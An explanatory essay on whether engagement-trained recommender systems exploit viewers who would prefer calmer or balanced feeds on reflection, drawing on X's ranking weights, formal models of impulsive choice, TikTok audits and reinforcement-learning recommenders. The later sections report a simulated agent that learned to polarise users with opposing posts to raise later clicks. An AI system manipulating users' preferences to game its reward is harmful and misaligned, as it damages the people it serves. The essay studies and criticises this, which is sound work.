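# Do recommendation agents exploit viewers who would prefer balanced content on reflection?

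## What would it mean for a recommender to exploit its viewers?

A recommender system, or recommender, chooses and orders the videos, posts and articles that a person sees on a service such as YouTube, Facebook or X. Most large recommenders learn from engagement, the record of how long people watch and what they click, like, reply to and share. People often say afterwards that they wanted something other than what they engaged with. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether recommenders that learn from engagement take advantage of this gap.

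A viewer might finish every heated political clip in her feed and then, when a friend asks about it that evening, say she had wanted something calmer and more varied. The service records which clips she finished but not what she told her friend, so it will probably show her more heated clips tomorrow. Many people would call that exploitation, but the word covers several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

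### How a recommender chooses

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code behind its For You feed, which makes it a convenient example. According to X's notes on the code (2026), the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole network for posts that match her past engagement on a learned numerical measure. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 version, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 35 reach her screen.

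A neural network then takes her engagement history and makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. Most are probabilities: that she will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system combines them into one number,

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

where P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action and wᵢ is the weight that X has assigned to it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the August weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. That is a mistake, because the weights multiply this viewer's predicted probabilities and not a count of what other people have done. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs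 a large weight to affect the score at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that the viewer has a 5% chance of liking a heated clip, a 4% chance of replying to it and a 0.2% chance of pressing "not interested". The formula gives the clip a score of 0.025 + 0.2 − 0.086, or about 0.14. A calm clip that she is twice as likely to like, but has only a 0.5% chance of replying to and a 0.1% chance of dismissing, scores about 0.03. The heated clip ranks higher because she is more likely to reply to it. If her chance of pressing "not interested" on it rose to 0.5%, its score would fall below 0.01 and the calm clip would rank higher. So the formula can account for her objection, but only if she tends to press the button.

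The weights also change. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, discussing an earlier release, noted that platforms adjust them frequently. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code in early December 2026, lists the weight for "not interested" as −55.72 and for a like as 0.708. Since August, the penalty has grown in absolute terms but shrunk slightly relative to a like.

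After scoring the posts, the system sorts them with some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author, and shows the viewer the top of the list. Her behaviour then becomes data for the next round of training. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. A recommender's policy is its rule for picking items based on the information it has about a viewer. Researchers call the system a recommendation agent when it learns that policy from the results of its own choices.

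Other services work in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a process that narrows the available videos to about 1,000 and orders them by what the viewer is "most likely to engage with". *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube's engineers split the job into gathering videos and ranking them.

### Why behaviour became the target

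Early recommenders relied heavily on ratings. Behavioural data displaced them for practical reasons, which *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) describes fairly while objecting to the result. People produce behavioural data simply by using a service, whereas rating something takes effort. Behaviour also predicts later behaviour very well, and in many applications recommendations based on it get a better response. Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than ratings. Meta counts billions of examples from likes and other interactions.

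It matters which behaviour a company optimises for. YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time rather than clicks because ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that people open and then abandon (hardikp, 2017, *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*). Using watch time corrects that mismatch between what people do and what they want, but it doesn't help the viewer with the heated clips, who watches them to the end.

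Ekstrand and Willemsen used the term "behaviourism" for building and judging recommenders on behaviour alone, and ignoring what users say when it conflicts with what they do. In an example they took from Neil Hunt's 2014 talk about Netflix, the company's main measure, whether people watch, cannot distinguish a subscriber who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it. They wanted designers to keep using behavioural data, but also to collect users' stated wishes and goals and take seriously the cases where these conflict with the behavioural data.

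Nine years later, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complained in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that optimisation on historical data still dominated recommender research. Industry practice has shifted somewhat. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learns from survey answers to supplement the usual signals from likes and watch time. Randomly chosen users see the survey in their feed. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the question is "How well does this video match your interests?", answered on a five-point scale. A viewer could truthfully answer five for every heated clip and still want fewer of them.

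### What she wants, and what balance is

In economics, a person's revealed preference is what their actions suggest they want. *Compass* (2026), a paper on bringing users' reflections into their feeds, traces the practice of learning from clicks and watch time to this idea. By this measure, the viewer wants heated clips. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, to a friend or in a survey. The two can overlap, since pressing "not interested" is both an action and a fairly plain statement. They can also conflict within minutes, as Meta has seen when people like a post and then ask to see less of the same.

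The viewer's reflective preference is what she would want after adequate thought and with adequate information. Nobody can observe it directly. What she told her friend is evidence, but she may have wanted to sound sensible, been thinking only of the last clip, or had no clear idea of what would fill a calmer feed. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, discusses a related notion, the second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. It borrows Schuster and Lazar's example of someone who falls for celebrity clickbait and would rather not be so inclined, and it argues that no system can infer that second-order preference from behavioural data. Second-order preferences are not always reflective, however. A person can feel guilty about watching soap operas only because her parents disapproved of them.

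When someone says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. The person may misunderstand her own desires, in which case a recommender that ignores her words and follows her behaviour will serve her well. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour and wish to change it, in which case the same recommender will reinforce what she is trying to stop. The logs look identical in both cases. (Whether her reflective preference ought to override her choice, even when someone can establish what it is, is a moral question that no log or survey settles.)

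Her request for something "calmer and more varied" is also ambiguous, because a feed can be balanced in viewpoint, in tone, or between light and serious material. A feed that alternates furious posts from the left and the right is balanced in viewpoint but not in tone. A feed of patient policy explainers from a single party is moderate in tone, but it is one-sided and has nothing light in it. Adding cookery videos to either feed would improve the mix of light and serious material without changing the politics. X's rule against repeated authors doesn't ensure any of the three kinds of balance, since eight angry posts by eight different people would satisfy it.

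Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users which tweets they wanted to see and built a hypothetical feed from the answers. It contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents than Twitter's own ranking did, but it may also have leaned further towards views the users already held. A reflective preference also need not be a preference for balance, since someone might think hard about it and conclude that she wants only her own side's commentary, delivered calmly.

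### Three claims about exploitation

Suppose a viewer sees 100 clips picked at random. She finishes 50 of them, and on reflection she would reject 10 of those. The service then trains a ranker to show clips she is likely to finish.

In one possible outcome, she now finishes 90 clips out of 100 and would reject 18 of the 90. The rejected share is still one in five. This is a proxy error, because finishing a clip is a flawed measure of wanting it, but optimisation has not made the flaw worse. She regrets 18 clips, up from ten, and is glad of 72, up from 40. Exploitation seems too strong a word for this, though a critic could fault the service for using a poor measure when a better one was available.

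In another outcome she finishes 90 clips and would reject 45. The system has been exploiting the gap between her behaviour and her reflective preference. If π stands for the policy, the quantity of interest is

r(π) = Pr(she would reject the clip on reflection, given that she finished it under π),

and the claim is that r(π) rises as π puts more effort into raising engagement. This can happen if the clips that are hardest to stop watching are disproportionately ones she would rather have skipped. A ranker that selects for completion will then select for those clips without any information about regret. Lerman offers a reason to expect such a pattern. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system that learns to predict behaviour will lean on them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations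 in activity-travel behavior* (2026) credits Anwar and Hardt with a formal version of the claim, in which a recommender steers people towards options with high engagement and low satisfaction. It need not hold everywhere. The model in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which divides each user into an impulsive and a thoughtful self, allows extra engagement to leave people better or worse off depending on the content.

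In both outcomes, the viewer's preferences stay fixed. A recommender might also change them. Months of heated clips could leave her angrier at the other party and more likely to finish the next clip about it, and a policy could increase engagement by causing that change. Researchers call it a preference shift when what a viewer sees changes what she wants. From outside, this is easy to confuse with the system learning preferences she already had. If her feed grows more heated between January and June, her preferences may have changed, or the system may have taken until June to learn what she wanted in January.

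A preference shift can also hide the damage. If she came to approve of the heated clips, her behaviour would again match her reflective judgement, r(π) would fall, and a satisfaction survey would show an improvement. Lerman warns that exposure may change values as well as behaviour, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

### What would count as evidence

To establish a proxy error, researchers need to ask viewers to judge items they have engaged with, preferably after giving them time to think, and then asking again to check whether their answers change. If viewers consistently rejected a substantial share of these items, that would support the claim. If the rejections disappeared when the questions were improved, the original survey would be at fault.

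To say that a recommender exploits the gap is to claim that optimising for engagement raises that share, so testing the claim takes at least two feeds. The cleanest test would draw both from the same pool of posts, vary only the weight that the ranking gives to predicted engagement, and ask the same viewers about the posts they finished. A rejected share that rises with the weight would support the claim, and a flat or falling one would count against it. Auditors of real platforms can seldom adjust the ranking, so they usually compare the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows recent posts from followed accounts, newest first. Milli and colleagues point out that the engagement-ranked feed could be more emotional because it plays on people's biases, but it could equally be because people like the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow and have no other way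 to ask for them. An audit therefore has to measure what users want as well as what the algorithm amplifies. Even then, the feeds differ in more than how strongly they optimise for engagement, since the engagement-ranked one also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Testing for a preference shift requires comparing different viewers. Researchers would randomly assign viewers to different feeds for weeks or months, then show everyone the same set of clips. If the groups responded differently, the feeds changed them. Similar responses would be evidence against a shift, provided the study was large and long enough to detect one. A difference alone would not show exploitation, because good teachers and newspapers also change what people want. Researchers would also need to show that the change made viewers easier to engage and that the policy favoured it for that reason. One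 sign would be that a system optimised for long-run engagement moved people further in that direction than a system optimised only for the next click.

None of these findings would depend on anybody's intentions. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, though the guest had been hoping the bowl would go away. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it serves them badly because it mistakes consumption for enjoyment. Commercial motives may well explain why a company keeps an objective after learning of its faults. The young American adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) attributed the continued use of engagement metrics to the interests of platforms. Such motives are relevant to who is to blame, but not to whether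 r(π) rises.

By the same reasoning, a mismatch between surveys and clicks does not by itself establish any of the three claims. Even a proxy error needs more support, because the survey may be wrong about what people want. Nor does a large mismatch show whether the ranking helped or harmed users. According to Social Media Today, Meta found that its recommendations had reached only 48.3% alignment with users' true interests before it introduced the survey. Ranking by engagement had helped users considerably if randomly chosen videos would have reached 20%, but had worked against them if random videos would have reached 60%.

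## How can more watching leave a viewer worse off?

If a viewer stays on a service only while the next clip is worth more to her than anything else she could be doing, a longer session means she found more clips worth watching. A company that lengthens her sessions is then serving her well. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to one part of the viewer but not to another.

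### A viewer with two selves

In the model, two selves share control of the viewer. The thoughtful self looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the viewer's own. The impulsive self reacts faster, but only to the clip just watched. If that clip appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to continue.

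Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of a clip to the thoughtful self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span, is the chance after each clip that the thoughtful self is still interested.
- p, the pull, is the chance that a clip hooks the impulsive self. The paper's word is "moreishness", by analogy with crisps.

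The session divides at the point where the thoughtful self has had enough. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each clip, so she watches 1/(1−q) wanted clips on average, each with a net value of v − W. If the last of these failed to hook her, she leaves at once. Otherwise she watches another, and goes on until a clip fails to hook her. The number of extra clips is zero with probability 1 − p, one with probability p(1−p), and so on, which averages out at p/(1−p). The extra clips bring her nothing and cost her W each. Adding the two parts together gives

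expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p),

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The thoughtful self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do. If the expected utility is negative, the viewer stays away, and her watch time and utility are both zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the viewer wants five clips on average and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens as the pull increases and nothing else changes.

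| Pull (p) | Clips per session | Unwanted clips | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted share of what she watches, r(π), rises from 0% to 17%, then 38%, then 50%. Because it rises with engagement here, the model's well-meaning platform ends up exploiting the gap.

A company that recorded only session length would see a viewer's sessions grow steadily longer, then stop abruptly when she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, sessions are longest exactly where her utility reaches zero. They compare the abrupt stop to going "cold turkey", and note that people who publicly delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

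### Two feeds with the same sessions

Better content also lengthens sessions. With no pull, raising the span from 0.8 to 0.875 increases the average session from five clips to eight. That is the same increase as when the pull rose to 0.75, but her utility is now 8, compared with 2 in that case.

The company cannot tell from the average alone which change it has made. A full record of session lengths could separate these two changes, because single-clip sessions make up 5% of the total when the pull has risen and 12.5% when the span has. But some other pairs of feeds can't be separated even with a full record. The numbers of wanted and unwanted clips follow distributions of the same form, so swapping the values of the span and the pull leaves every session length exactly as likely as before. If v = 3 and W = 1, a feed with a span of 0.75 and a pull of 0.5 gives the viewer a utility of 7. Swapping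 the two values lowers her utility to 1, though the average session is still five clips.

Engagement can also be a misleading measure of utility when content has no pull. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must have either more pull, or a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With no pull and W = 1, a viewer whose feed has v = 3 and q = 0.8 watches five clips and gets a utility of 10. If the feed has v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, she watches ten clips and gets a utility of 5. But if nothing on the service has much pull and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. The harm therefore depends on what content the service has to choose from, which the theory cannot determine.

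The paper suggests several kinds of evidence that could show whether more watching leaves a viewer worse off. A company might ask people after each session how worthwhile it was, and check whether the longer sessions were the better ones. But in the model, longer sessions can be better on average even when the feed is already harming the viewer, as in the third row of the table, where the pull has reduced the viewer's utility from five units to two. It is safer to compare versions of the feed and check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction.

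A company could also count how many people open its app. If sessions grow longer while that number falls, the cause is probably pull. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats a user's probability of returning as evidence of longer-term satisfaction. A rush of departures after each break reminder also points to high pull, because viewers who are still interested will ignore the reminder, while those who have lost interest but kept watching get a chance to leave.

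### Mixing calm and heated clips

In the model, if a service draws each clip at random from several sources in fixed proportions, the viewer behaves as though there were one source with the averaged pull, span and value. This is because she decides whether to continue before she sees the next clip, so she can respond only to what she expects on average.

Suppose calm explainers have a value of 2 and no pull, while heated clips have a value of 2.6 and a pull of 0.75. The span is 0.8 for both, and W = 1. A viewer watches five clips if the feed is all calm and eight if it is all heated, and her utility is 5 in both cases. If two-thirds of the clips are heated, she watches six and her utility is 6. She does best with a mixed feed, but a company that maximises session length would remove the calm clips.

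This depends on the heated clips being worth more to her than the calm ones. If both had a value of 2, her best feed would be entirely calm. A mixed feed also does not show that a company is looking after its viewers. A feed made up only of heated clips with a value of 2 and a pull of 0.9 would drive her away, so the feed that maximises her session length would be about 7% calm. That is just enough to keep her coming back, and it would leave her with a utility of zero.

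She doesn't value variety for its own sake in any of these cases. As long as her interest in the session lasts, the tenth heated clip is worth as much to her as the first. Balancing viewpoints doesn't matter to her either, because clips from opposing parties are interchangeable if they have the same value, span and pull. So the model explains how ranking by engagement could remove a mix that a viewer would prefer, but it gives no reason to expect that viewers would prefer a mix on reflection.

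### Choosing from a menu

On YouTube's home page or on Netflix, the viewer picks from a menu, and the danger is less that she stays too long than that she picks the wrong thing. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model this choice. Each item has an enrichment, which is its real value to a particular viewer, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal apart from that value. The viewer picks the item with the highest choice score,

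choice score = λ_C × enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × temptation,

where λ_C is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her menu always includes an outside option, such as another app or going to bed. After watching something she rates it, and the rating rises with a feedback score of the same form but with a different weight, λ_F. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C, on the grounds that people deliberate more when they rate than when they choose.

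Take a viewer with a choice weight of 0.4 and a feedback weight of 0.8.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Clip | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Outside option | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | – |

If the service recommends only the documentary, she watches it and gains 8. If it adds the clip to the menu, she watches the clip and gains 3, although she would have rated the documentary higher. In a standard model, an extra recommendation is harmless because the viewer can ignore it. In this model, it can do any amount of harm if it is tempting enough and poor enough. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar effect when they extend their own model to menus. More options improve the best available choice but also raise the chance that one of them draws in the impulsive self.

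Recommending the most enriching item can also leave a viewer worse off. If the temptation of the outside option rises to 7, its choice score becomes 4.6, just above the documentary's. A service that recommends only the documentary then loses her to the outside option, from which she gains 1. It would do better to recommend the clip. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a story about one of them, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

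The best policy is provably "locally greedy". In each round, the service calculates the enrichment the viewer can expect from each available item if it is the only recommendation, then recommends the item with the highest value. Suppose the outside option has a temptation of 5 on half of all evenings and 7 on the other half. The documentary gives an expected enrichment of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and the clip gives 3, so the service should recommend the documentary even though the viewer will choose the outside option half the time. It should switch to the clip only if the more tempting outside option is available on more than five evenings in seven.

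The service doesn't need to plan beyond the current round, but the proof assumes that it knows everything about the viewer and her alternatives except which outside option she has that evening. The policy can also make recommendations that go against the company's interest. For example, the best recommendation for a student who ought to be revising may be something dull enough that she stops watching and goes back to work.

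In practice, a service would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from the gap between users' ratings and their choices. Anwar and colleagues first tried this method on simulated users. When the outside options were worse than the service's own content, recommending by predicted clicks gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings, because it kept them away from those options.

They then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The data don't show which films people chose from which menus, so they had to simulate the choices. They sampled some users and films, treated each sampled rating as a choice from a reconstructed menu, and counted any film outside the sample as an outside option. They also assumed that the ratings reflect enrichment alone. From the simulated choices and the ratings, they estimated how tempting each film was. They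 then ran 50 rounds of simulated viewing, in which their recommender beat one based on ratings and one based on clicks.

The test could hardly have come out differently, because the simulated viewers followed the model, with the estimated temptations taken as the truth, and the theorem guarantees that the locally greedy policy is best under those conditions. The test shows that researchers can fit the model to real ratings and gives some idea of how large the gain would be if the model were right, but it does not show that real people choose films this way. The method also has to assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because otherwise it could not separate enrichment from temptation.

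### Missing what she never sees

A viewer can lose out even when nothing tempts her. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that shows two items at a time, from which the viewer takes whichever she values more, or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items delight a few people and put off the rest. If 1% of viewers are fans, for instance, a fan values a niche item at 99 and everyone else values it at −1, so the average is zero. When fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement shows two popular items every time, and the service never learns who the fans are.

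Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and drops the niche item once the viewer's choices suggest she is not a fan. If fans are very rare, the average viewer sees the niche item for little more than one round. For a service that values each round at 99% of the one before, the switch lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a service that values only the next click, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise utility by 29.3%.

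The two effects differ so much in size because a click counts the same whether the viewer is mildly pleased or has found her favourite thing on the service. But the 53% depends heavily on how the model is set up. The rarer the fans are, the more each of them is assumed to gain, so their combined gain never shrinks. Nearly all other viewers gain nothing, or lose a little during the trial. In simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, and a service that had no advance information about that spread, the pattern held where few people liked the niche items.

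The viewer would not reject anything she watched, so this does not exploit the gap, and r(π) could be zero even though she missed what she would have liked best. Finding such cases requires data on how people respond to items the usual ranking would not have shown them. The model also gives a reason for variety that is unrelated to temptation, but it applies only at the start, because the service shows her more of the same once it has learned what she likes.

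### Steering the feed back

A viewer who suspects that her feed works against her interests might try to retrain it by refusing heated clips. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worthwhile. In the model, her thoughtful self decides whether to start a clip, and her impulsive self determines how long she watches. The algorithm maximises watch time and infers what kind of viewer she is from the clips she starts. Everyone watches heated clips for longer. She gets more out of calm clips, but other viewers really do prefer heated ones. If there are enough of those viewers, the algorithm serves heated clips to anyone who has not shown that she prefers calm ones.

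Suppose that a calm clip is worth 10 to her and a heated one 8. Refusing a heated clip costs her 8 now and brings her calm clips from the next recommendation onwards. If she values each step at a fraction γ of the one before, accepting heated clips indefinitely is worth 8/(1−γ), and refusing is worth 10γ/(1−γ). Refusing is better if γ exceeds 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), which here must be longer than five recommendations. In general the horizon must exceed

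r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(heated)),

where r is the value of each kind of clip to her. If the heated clip were worth 9.5, she would have to look twenty recommendations ahead. If it were worth only 2, she would hardly need to look ahead at all. So steering takes most patience when the heated clips are nearly as good as the calm ones. A viewer who lacks that patience accepts whatever comes, and her record then looks like that of someone who prefers heated clips.

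A button makes steering easier for the viewer, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose that heated clips hold her twice as long as calm ones and that pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1. The horizon she needs then falls from 5 to 3.5. She can press the button and still watch up to half of the heated clips, instead of refusing them all, so she gives up less to signal her preference.

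The algorithm in this model has information about how each kind of viewer behaves, and can identify which kind she is from a single refusal. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how a real feed responds to refusals. They ran automated accounts on TikTok and gave them all the same history of watching cooking videos, copied from one account, so that they differed only in what they did next. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no history. The researchers then tested cooking, fitness and sports betting, five times each. In ten of the fifteen runs, marking videos "Not interested" cut the topic by significantly more than skipping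 them did.

So TikTok's feed does respond, and a deliberate signal works better than a skip, as one would expect from Shirali's model. But the button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press, and the effect can wear off. When accounts that had skipped a topic for 200 videos began watching it again, they soon saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It happened less often to accounts that had used the button. A feed ought to respond when a viewer's interest revives, but an evening of watching produces the same data whether she has given in or changed her mind.

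People might give up on a control that automated accounts would keep using. In the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking posts "Not interested". One found that doing so repeatedly brought in more niche content and made the feed more diverse. Others thought the platforms responded slowly or not at all.

### What the models take for granted

The losses in the first table come from treating the unwanted clips as worthless. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counts for half a unit per clip, the viewer's utility at a pull of 0.75 is 3.5 instead of 2. If it counts for a full unit, as much as whatever else she could have been doing, longer sessions do her no harm. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the thoughtful self speaks for the person, which some philosophers would dispute. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose between their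 recommender and one that maximises engagement, and predict that everyone would choose theirs. But they assume that the thoughtful self makes that choice, so their prediction is not evidence that it should.

The viewer in the two-selves model also forecasts her own behaviour correctly, at least on average, so her utility never falls below zero. Suppose the pull is really 0.9 but she believes it is 0.75. She opens the app expecting to gain 2, watches 14 clips and ends up with −4. She will keep doing this until she corrects her estimate, so the model understates the harm to viewers who underestimate the pull.

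Another assumption is that every clip in a session comes from the same distribution. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a session uses up very little of the available content. But the feed may still change, because it adapts as the viewer watches. When Kaplan and colleagues had an account search for cooking videos and then watch every one it was shown, cooking made up 44.5% of its first 200 recommendations, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. A feed that adapts this quickly could shift toward the clips that hook her while she is still watching, and the pull would then rise during the session. It could also fall if she skipped the clips she didn't want.

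Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the viewer stays the same from one session to the next. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, drop this assumption. In their model, good recommendations make people use a service more often, but long stretches of use wear down their interest. A company that cared about engagement over months would then have its own reasons to suggest a break, and its interests would partly coincide with the viewer's. Habit can have the opposite effect, with use leading to more use. If the clips she watches today make tomorrow's harder to stop watching, their pull depends on her history as well as their content, and a recommender can increase it through what it shows her now. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge recent evidence that habit formation may contribute a great deal to overuse, but they leave it out of their model.

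## When does an agent gain by changing what viewers want?

If watching heated clips this week makes a viewer like them more next week, a recommender that learns only to predict her next click will adjust to her new taste after it changes. If the recommender instead learns from a whole month of clicks, an early clip that makes her more likely to click later would earn credit for those later clicks, and the system could learn to show such clips for that reason.

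### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Engineers who want a recommender to take later results into account usually treat recommendation as a Markov decision process and train the system by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the usual set-up, which has five parts:

- The state is what the system has on record about the viewer, mainly how she responded to recent recommendations.
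- An action is the item, or set of items, that the system shows her.
- The reward is a number based on her engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much a reward loses in value for each step it lies in the future.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

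r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and researchers call the policy myopic. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps away counts for about a third of a click now. If γ is 0.999, it counts for 99%.

The viewer's preferences do not appear in this sum and matter only because they affect the chance that she clicks. The state records them imperfectly. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate model therefore needs another variable for what the viewer thinks and cares about, which the system never observes.

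### The path through hidden opinion

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the process as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. Designers want the agent to earn its reward by the route

recommendation → her recorded response → reward,

which amounts to showing her something she likes. But what she reads can also alter her opinions, and that creates another route:

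recommendation → her hidden opinions → her response to a later recommendation → later reward.

An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable when a path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. This means the agent might get more reward if it could set the variable as well as choose its action. The term describes the diagram and implies nothing about the agent's motives.

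Kasirzadeh and Evans say an agent can learn what they call user tampering if it can affect the viewer's opinions and some change in those opinions would raise its expected reward. The agent actually exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. Researchers can create a setting where recommendations cannot affect preferences in a simulation, but not on a real platform.

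The definition also covers changes that can benefit users. A music service would be tampering if it played a difficult album early on because listeners who got used to it went on to enjoy more of the catalogue. So finding that an agent tampers with viewers doesn't establish that they are worse off.

### What an agent learned to do with thirty posts

To test whether an agent would learn to get more clicks by changing a user's opinions, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated one that shows a user thirty political posts in a row. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns the agent one point. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. For the "moderate left" user, the chances are 30% for the left, 25% for the centre and 10% for the right. Two right-wing users mirror these, and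 a fifth user prefers the centre. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than one, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. The rule simplifies a finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

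Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers the expected clicks now by 0.3, but adds 0.04 to her chance of clicking on each later left-wing post. This raises the expected total if at least eight recommendations remain. Over thirty recommendations, a myopic agent would show her only left-wing posts and could expect 12 clicks, whereas an agent that shows her seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones can expect about 18.

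Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their agent by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, with γ set at 0.999, and then ran 10,000 sessions with each user. In the first quarter of a session, the agent showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. With the centrist, whom no post could polarise, it settled on centrist posts. The same phases appeared with users whose click probabilities it had not encountered in training.

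In this simulation, the tampering feed harms users by showing them opposing political views. An auditor who counted viewpoints would have found it more balanced than a feed that showed left-wing users only left-wing posts.

A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had performed best so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy polarised its users too. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much an agent would have earned without changing users' opinions.

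### Forecasting a shift before it happens

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for how their users changed. A company doesn't know that rule for its own users, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning it from logs. They assume that the company knows the choice rule, meaning how people choose from a menu given their preferences at the time. A neural network takes a viewer's past menus and choices as input and produces a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a prediction of her next choice, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. The network can therefore learn to estimate preferences from choices, without anyone observing the preferences directly.

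To forecast the effect of a new policy, the company uses the policy to produce a menu, draws a pick from the model, adds both to the viewer's history and repeats. It can do this thousands of times before any viewer sees the new feed.

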